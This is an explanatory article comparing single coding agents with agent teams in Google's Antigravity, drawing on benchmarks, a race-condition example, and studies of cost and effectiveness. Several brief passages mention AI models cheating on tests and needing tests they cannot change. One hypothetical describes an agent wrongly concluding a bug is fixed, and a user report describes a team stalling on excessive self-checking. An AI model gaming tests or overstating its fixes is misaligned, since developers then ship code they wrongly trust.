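Agents can use the existing program to check whether a faster version still gives acceptable results. Timing the new version then takes seconds or minutes, so the team can try many ideas without asking a person which one is better. Park and colleagues' communicating agents did well when they had this kind of clear measure.

Measurement is important because plausible optimisations often fail. *Speeding up gearhash on ARM64 (2× faster)* (Reis, 2026) describes adding SIMD code for ARM processors to gearhash, a small Rust library that helps backup programs split files into pieces. A direct translation of the existing SIMD code was slower than code without SIMD, because each calculation needed the result of the one before, so the processor had to wait even if it could do several at once. After Reis reorganised the calculations, the library was about twice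 as fast as before at typical settings. An agent that assumed SIMD is faster would have stopped at the slow version, but a single measurement would have shown it that something was wrong.

Speed work is also attractive because many programs use the same few small libraries, so making one library faster can benefit the users of many programs. Lemire (2026), in *A summer of AI optimization*, lists several such libraries that he maintains or helps to maintain. For example, simdjson reads JSON data for Node.js, and fast_float converts text to numbers in the Chromium browser.

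But a team that tries many changes will mistake some timing noise for improvements. If timings vary by 2% (one standard deviation) from run to run and agents measure 100 changes that don't affect speed once each, the best of them will look about 5% faster. When the team measures that change again, it should therefore discard the first result.

### How a benchmark can mislead

A benchmark measures only the situations its author thought of. *Faster Maps* (Almog, 2026) gives an example from ParparVM, a system for running Java programs. ParparVM's usual hash-table benchmark showed no problem because it mostly looked up keys that existed. When Almog looked up a missing key three million times, the test took 32.7 seconds, or about 11 microseconds per lookup, which is extremely slow for a hash table.

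A search can stop as soon as it finds its key, but if the key is missing, the search has to continue until the key can be ruled out, which in many designs means reaching an empty slot. This can take thousands of steps if the full slots form long runs. Inserting a new key involves the same kind of search, so Google's insert benchmark for ParlayHash would probably have revealed such a fault, while a benchmark of successful lookups would not have.

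Which hash table is faster also depends on how many entries it holds. CockroachDB, a database project, publishes a Swiss table for the programming language Go. In the project's tests, it was much faster than Go's own table at large sizes, but slower for some tables with six or fewer entries, because Go had a fast path for them. A program that creates millions of tiny tables could therefore run slower after switching to a design that is faster in most benchmarks.

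Averages can hide this kind of loss. *Change inline hint for general_matrix_vector_product&lt;&gt;::run() to gain performance* is a merge request for the same area of Eigen as the team's fast paths, though not by Google's agents. It reports tests with three compilers and five problem sizes. Several multiplications with small matrices became significantly faster and a few tests became slower, while the average for each size improved or stayed the same. The merge request reports every change of more than 10% in either direction along with the averages.

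A list like this would be as useful here as for the processor simulator's timing errors. If nine tests become 10% faster and the tenth loses 30% of its speed, the geometric mean (the usual average for speed ratios) still shows a gain of about 5%. Maintainers who had the individual results could accept the fast path only for the sizes where it helps, or ask the contributor to fix the slow case first.

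## How a team differs from a single agent in Antigravity

Google does not appear to have published a test of /teamwork against a single agent with the same model and budget. Its May post and August summary contain no such comparison, and Cornelißen mentions none in the article on the November announcement. It is therefore unclear how far one Gemini 4 agent would have got with Zircon in the same two weeks. Other researchers have compared single agents with teams on smaller programming tasks. In the most relevant study, the teams cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much as single agents and passed only slightly more tests.

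### Four ways to give Antigravity a task

A plain request in Antigravity starts a single agent. A developer can instead type /boost, /teamwork or /swarm. The newest is /swarm, which Google's documentation page *Swarm (/swarm)* describes as a group of named agents that split a task, work in parallel and coordinate on a shared message board.

| | Single agent | /boost | /teamwork | /swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
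| Division of work | One agent does everything or hands parts to subagents | Several agents try to solve the same problem | An Orchestrator sets milestones and starts agents with different roles | Named agents split the task |
| Communication | Subagents report to the agent that started them | A final step combines the results | Agents send reports to the Orchestrator and share files | Agents post on a message board |
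| Checking | The agent runs tests, then the developer reviews the change | Agents verify the attempts before combining them | Other agents and automatic checks | A verifier |
| Length of a run | Seconds to hours | Probably minutes to hours | Hours or days | Unclear |
| Cost | Lowest | Several attempts instead of one | Up to a week's quota for one or two tasks | Rises with the number of agents |
| When a person steps in | During the run and at the end | Mostly at the end | At the end, or when the team needs permission or credits | Mostly at the end |

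The entries on time, cost and human involvement for /boost and /swarm are estimates from how the commands work.

The biggest difference with /teamwork is that the developer sees less of the work as it happens. An ordinary agent shows its plan, so the developer can correct a misunderstanding after five minutes, while a team may build on the same misunderstanding for two days.

Google explained in May that teams follow the permissions the user has set for the project. If some commands require approval, a team running overnight could stop and wait until the developer is awake to give it. Looser permissions avoid the delay but let dozens of agents run commands that nobody has reviewed.

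In the same post, Google argued that a developer supervising an agent cares whether it thinks too long or takes unnecessary steps, while someone who comes back later for the result only cares whether the model was smart enough to produce it. This is too simple, because the customer pays for the unnecessary steps either way, and in a team many agents may take them at once.

Developers can also get some of the benefit of parallel work without a team. Copes runs several ordinary conversations at once, each in its own project. Three single agents fixing three unrelated bugs need no orchestrator or message board, and the developer can review each repair as it arrives.

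### A race condition with a single agent

A race condition is an error that depends on the timing of parallel steps. Suppose the running-pace app also stores each runner's total distance for the year. A runner has covered 100 km, and then a phone uploads a 10 km run while a watch uploads a 5 km run.

| Step | Phone's upload | Watch's upload | Stored total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 100 km | | 100 km |
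| 2 | | Reads 100 km | 100 km |
| 3 | Writes 110 km | | 110 km |
| 4 | | Writes 105 km | 105 km |

The total should be 115 km, but the watch's upload has overwritten the phone's. If the two uploads are a second apart, nothing goes wrong, so an ordinary test passes.

According to Google, an agent in Antigravity can take on a bug by reproducing the problem, writing a test case and implementing a fix. In this example, reproducing the problem is the hardest step. The agent could repeatedly start two uploads at once, but the error might appear only once in 500 attempts. A better test, which fails every time with the faulty code, pauses the first upload after it has read the total, lets the second finish, and then lets the first continue.

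The agent can then replace the separate read and write with a single database instruction, "add 10 to the total". The database completes this instruction before another upload can change the total, so neither run gets lost.

Without the better test, the agent could easily conclude that it had fixed the error when it hadn't. It might add a short random delay before each upload, which makes the error rarer without removing it. Passing the original test 1,000 times in a row would be weak evidence that the repair worked, because an error that appears on average once in 500 attempts has about a 14% chance of not appearing in 1,000 attempts even if the agent changes nothing.

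The developer gets a few changed lines and a test, which take perhaps five minutes to review. If they know the app, they may remember that deleting a run changes the total in the same unsafe way, and ask the agent to fix that too.

### How /boost would look for the cause

Google's documentation lists four uses for /boost, starting with race conditions. The others are algorithmic problems, difficult refactoring and root-cause investigations. Google divides a run into three phases. The example below applies them to a vaguer version of the bug, in which users have complained only that some totals are too low and nobody has mentioned phones or watches.

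1. **Goal and strategy.** The agents turn the complaint into something they can check, namely that the total must equal the sum of the stored runs. They also list possible causes. Two uploads may overwrite each other, the app may reject some runs as duplicates, or it may show an old total from a temporary copy.
2. **Parallel execution and verification.** One agent investigates each cause and has to support its explanation with a test that fails. Only the agent that suspects overwriting manages to write one.
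3. **Synthesis and delivery.** The command returns one answer with the cause, the repair and the test, and leaves out whatever the other two agents tried.

A single agent might notice some odd-looking code for detecting duplicates, assume it is causing the bug and spend an hour rewriting it. With /boost, one such mistake doesn't stop the other investigations.

The drawback is that two of the three parallel investigations find nothing. If the causes are equally likely, a single agent checking them one after another needs two investigations on average. The parallel version always runs three, so it does about 50% more work but takes half as long. This makes it most attractive when a fault is urgent or when a single agent has already failed to find it.

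### How a team can bring the error back

With /teamwork, an Explorer could look for every piece of code that changes a total, and might find the same error in the code for uploading, deleting, correcting and importing runs. A Worker would fix the errors, and a Critic could try combinations such as deleting one run while uploading another. Using a team is far too much effort for one faulty line, but it could be worthwhile for an app with forty.

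Now suppose the Orchestrator gives the repairs to two Workers. The first protects uploads with a lock, so only one upload at a time can read and write the total. The second makes each deletion a single database instruction. Each repair passes its own test, but the lock works only if all the code that changes the total uses it, and the deletion code doesn't. After an upload takes the lock and reads 100 km, a deletion can still reduce the total to 95 before the upload writes 110, which wrongly includes the deleted run.

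On a /swarm message board, the first agent could post that code must now take the lock before changing a total. The second agent can follow this rule if it reads the message before finishing its repair. Otherwise, the verifier might catch the fault, but only if it runs an upload and a deletion together instead of checking each agent's change separately.

Messages also take up room in the context window of every agent that reads them. If ten agents each post 20 messages of 200 tokens and read everyone else's, they read 360,000 tokens in total. Twenty agents would read about 1.5 million, so doubling the team roughly quadruples the reading.

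Agents in a team can create a race condition among themselves when two of them see that a task is free and both start on it. In course slides from UT Austin, each agent avoids this by creating a folder with the task's name to claim it. The computer lets only one agent create the folder, so the other has to pick a different task.

The same slides recommend giving each agent a separate working copy of the project so that agents can't overwrite each other's files, but warn that this isolation doesn't resolve dependencies between tasks. The two Workers could have made their incompatible repairs in separate copies, and combining those repairs could still have produced the faulty program.

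### Google's finding about closely connected code

Google analysed old runs when it developed /boost. According to Cornelißen, it found that successive rounds of implementing and revising worked better on closely connected code than splitting the work among parallel agents.

The app shows why this is plausible. An agent that fixes uploads and then deletions knows about the lock and can reuse it. It can also replace the lock with a database instruction everywhere and rerun all the tests. Parallel agents have to agree on an approach in advance or fix the conflict later.

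The finding is consistent with the parallel phase of /boost, where each agent investigates the whole problem. Those agents don't depend on each other's code, and the final step can keep one solution and drop the rest. When agents split one solution into parts, however, someone has to make the parts fit together. The order of work in the Rewrite pattern also avoids some of this trouble.

Cornelißen's account doesn't include the number of old runs or the size of the difference. Old runs are also weaker evidence than an experiment. If people mostly chose parallel agents for their hardest tasks, parallel work would look worse than it is.

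### What controlled studies found

A fair comparison between a team and a single agent requires equal token budgets. A team that uses four times as many tokens may do better only because it has more chances to find and fix mistakes, and a single agent given as many tokens might do just as well. Anthropic reported that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in how well its multi-agent research system performed.

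Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study from Google Research, Google DeepMind and MIT, tested 260 combinations of model, task and organisation with equal computing power. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- independent agents that don't communicate
- agents under a central orchestrator
- agents that exchange messages directly
- a mixture of central control and direct messages

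/teamwork most resembles the team with an orchestrator, and the message board makes /swarm more like the agents that exchange messages.

The teams' results ranged from 80.8% better than the single agent's to 70% worse. These figures are relative, so solving about 54% of tasks instead of 30% would count as 80.8% better. The best result came from a team led by an orchestrator on financial analysis, where agents can examine different parts of a company's accounts separately. The worst came from independent agents on a planning task where each step depends on the one before. Every kind of team did at least 39% worse than the single agent on that task, which fits Google's finding about connected code.

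An orchestrator also helped contain mistakes. Independent agents amplified errors in their working steps by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 when the orchestrator checked results before combining them.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to worsen results on tasks that a single agent already solved more than 45% of the time. That threshold is only a rough guide, because their formula explains about 37% of the variation in the results. Only two of the six sets of tasks involved software or command-line work, and the most extreme results came from other fields.

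*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) studied tasks much closer to Google's cases. Agents had to build whole programs in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The study compared a single agent working alone with a main agent that could start up to 20 subagents at once but didn't have to use any. The researchers drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks and scored the programs with tests the agents couldn't see.

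The first benchmark, NL2Repo, provides only a written specification of a Python library. The second, ProgramBench, also provides a working copy of the program that the agents have to rebuild. They can run it on any input and compare the output with their own program's, much as Google's team did with Spike.

With subagents, the programs passed about 1 to 5 percentage points more of the hidden tests, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. Lyu and colleagues also scored the unfinished programs every few minutes to compare the two setups at equal cost, and found that the single agent did as well or better.

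The gain on ProgramBench came mainly from the hard tasks. One of these was atlas, a tool for managing database structure. A single agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol stopped when its program passed 47% of the hidden tests, while the version with subagents reached 77%. The researchers then told the single agent to try out the reference program's whole public interface before writing any code, and to check all the behaviour it had recorded before finishing. With this instruction it reached 75% at a fraction of the team's cost, so it had mainly needed to check more, which it could do without subagents.

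The atlas result also shows that the 45% rule is only approximate. The single agent was already above 45%, and a team still added 30 points. However, the team spent more than the single agent, whereas Kim and colleagues kept the budgets equal.

Lyu and colleagues also ran both setups on three hard tasks until a budget of up to 20 hours of agent time ran out. The average run with subagents cost about $500, compared with under $20 for a run that the agent ended on its own. In these long runs, the setup with subagents eventually overtook the single agent at equal cost, unless its code broke.

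One reason seems to be that an agent with a very long conversation keeps making small changes to the same code without improving it much. When the researchers handed the code to a series of new single agents, each starting with an empty conversation, they made faster early progress in every comparison. Google's Orchestrator benefits from a similar fresh start when it hands over to a successor.

The other likely reason is the structure of the code. On delta, a program that displays the differences between files, the single agent put nearly everything in one file, and the version with subagents did clearly better at equal cost. Where the single agent divided its program into modules itself, the gap was small or reversed. But modules written by different agents sometimes didn't work together.

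Outside programming, *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents with teams on questions that require several facts in sequence. With the same number of reasoning tokens, single agents matched or beat the teams across three families of models. The paper suggests this is because agents lose information when they communicate. A summary can't contain more about the original problem than the text it summarises, and usually contains less.

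*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) adds that researchers derived such rules from tests without a user. It places the burden of proof on the multi-agent design when agents serve users. This is also a sensible starting point for ordinary work in Antigravity, where the developer can answer in seconds a question that a team might spend an hour guessing about.

None of these studies tested /teamwork. The subagents in Codex had no Auditor or other fixed roles, and even the longest runs were much shorter than the two weeks on Zircon. A kernel also has far more modules to divide among agents than a tool for displaying file differences. The studies are therefore good evidence about tasks a single agent can finish in an afternoon, but much weaker evidence about the largest migrations.

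### Quota use and one direct comparison

Desmack gave the same instructions to /teamwork-preview and to Antigravity's ordinary mode. The team did not finish the job, but the ordinary mode started some agents of its own and completed it. According to Desmack, the team spent most of its time running excessive tests and second-guessing itself.

The task was to restructure a program that runs language models on the CPU and GPU together. Such a program probably has closely connected parts, so the outcome fits Google's later finding. But the comparison covers only one attempt with each mode, on an early version and an older model, and another attempt might have had the opposite result.

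Another user in the same forum thread explained that, since introducing the command, Google had also split the Ultra plan into two levels, labelled x5 and x20. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) gives a starting price of $100 a month. If the labels refer to multiples of the same allowance, the cheaper level has a quarter of the quota. A team that uses up a week's quota on the $200 plan within two tasks might run out halfway through its first task on the cheaper one.

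The cost also depends on the model. In November, developers who pay by use paid $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Gemini 4 Carbon, and Keverenge reported that both prices would double on 1 December. The 339 million new input tokens for the May operating system would cost $678 at the old price and $1,356 at the new one, excluding cached text and output. A newer model might need fewer tokens for the same job, but a customer can't be sure of that before the first run.

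A cautious developer could first give a small part of the job to a single agent. If the agent finishes it, the developer knows what that part cost and can decide whether the rest can be split into independent pieces. If the agent fails because the instructions were unclear, a team would probably have failed for the same reason and cost several times as much.

### Whether stronger models will make teams unnecessary

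In May, Google wondered whether more intelligent models would force it to rethink the whole team design. Much of a team compensates for weaknesses in the models that may disappear. If a model could keep a whole project in its context window, check its work properly and stop cheating on tests, it would have less need for handovers, a Critic or an Auditor.

The atlas task supports this. A single agent passed 47% of the hidden tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and 88% with the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, and adding subagents to the newer model raised its score by only 2 points. Across the hard tasks, subagents helped the newer model less than the older one. Lyu and colleagues found that newer single agents worked longer and checked more before they stopped.

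With GPT-6.1 Sol, new sessions still made faster early progress than one long conversation, so a crowded context remained a problem for the newer model. A customer can fix this without a team by having one agent continue from another's files.

Speed is a better argument for parallel agents. If a migration needs 500 million tokens of code and reasoning, one agent producing 100 tokens per second would take 58 days. Five agents could finish in under 12 days if they never had to wait for each other. A stronger model may need fewer attempts, but on a large enough task, several agents will still finish sooner than one.

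Customers will also ask for more as models improve. Gemini 3.1 Pro could not build the operating system in May, but Gemini 3.5 Flash could, so that team became useful only with a stronger model. A single agent may soon be enough for such a small operating system, while teams move on to larger programs.

An agent that plans well has little need for an Explorer to write its strategy, so that role is likely to become less useful as agents improve. Tests that the coder can't change will probably remain useful for longer, because even a very capable agent can misunderstand a task. But a single agent can also work with tests it can't change, so they don't justify paying for 93 agents.

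### Whether people can review the code fast enough

Google also asked in May whether unattended agents would lead developers to test and verify less of the code they ship. If agents deliver changes that need ten hours of review a day and the developers have eight hours for it, the backlog grows by two hours a day and reaches 40 hours after 20 working days. The developers then have to slow the agents down, hire reviewers or read less carefully.

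Schwartz (2026), in *926 Steps, Two Lobotomies, and Zero Nudges*, cites a Harvard study of 718 companies. AI agents wrote 30% more code there, but review times rose by 49% and the companies closed no additional tickets (entries that track bugs and requested features), with the extra code apparently held up in review.

A team makes the problem harder because it can deliver so much code at once. A developer who reviews ten small changes a day from a single agent gradually learns how the program works. After a long /teamwork run, the same developer has to understand thousands of unfamiliar lines. Just reading the code for Zircon would take thousands of hours. Subagents produced shorter functions and separate files for Lyu and colleagues, which might help a little, since a reviewer can check a short function without keeping the whole program in mind.

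Agents can do some of the reviewing and may not need a team to do it. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) compared single agents with groups of specialised agents on two parts of code review, commenting on a change and improving the code. The single agents did about as well as the groups and sometimes better. A company could therefore have one agent read every change first and point out the riskiest parts. Its developers would still have to read those parts and occasionally sample the rest to find out what the agent misses.
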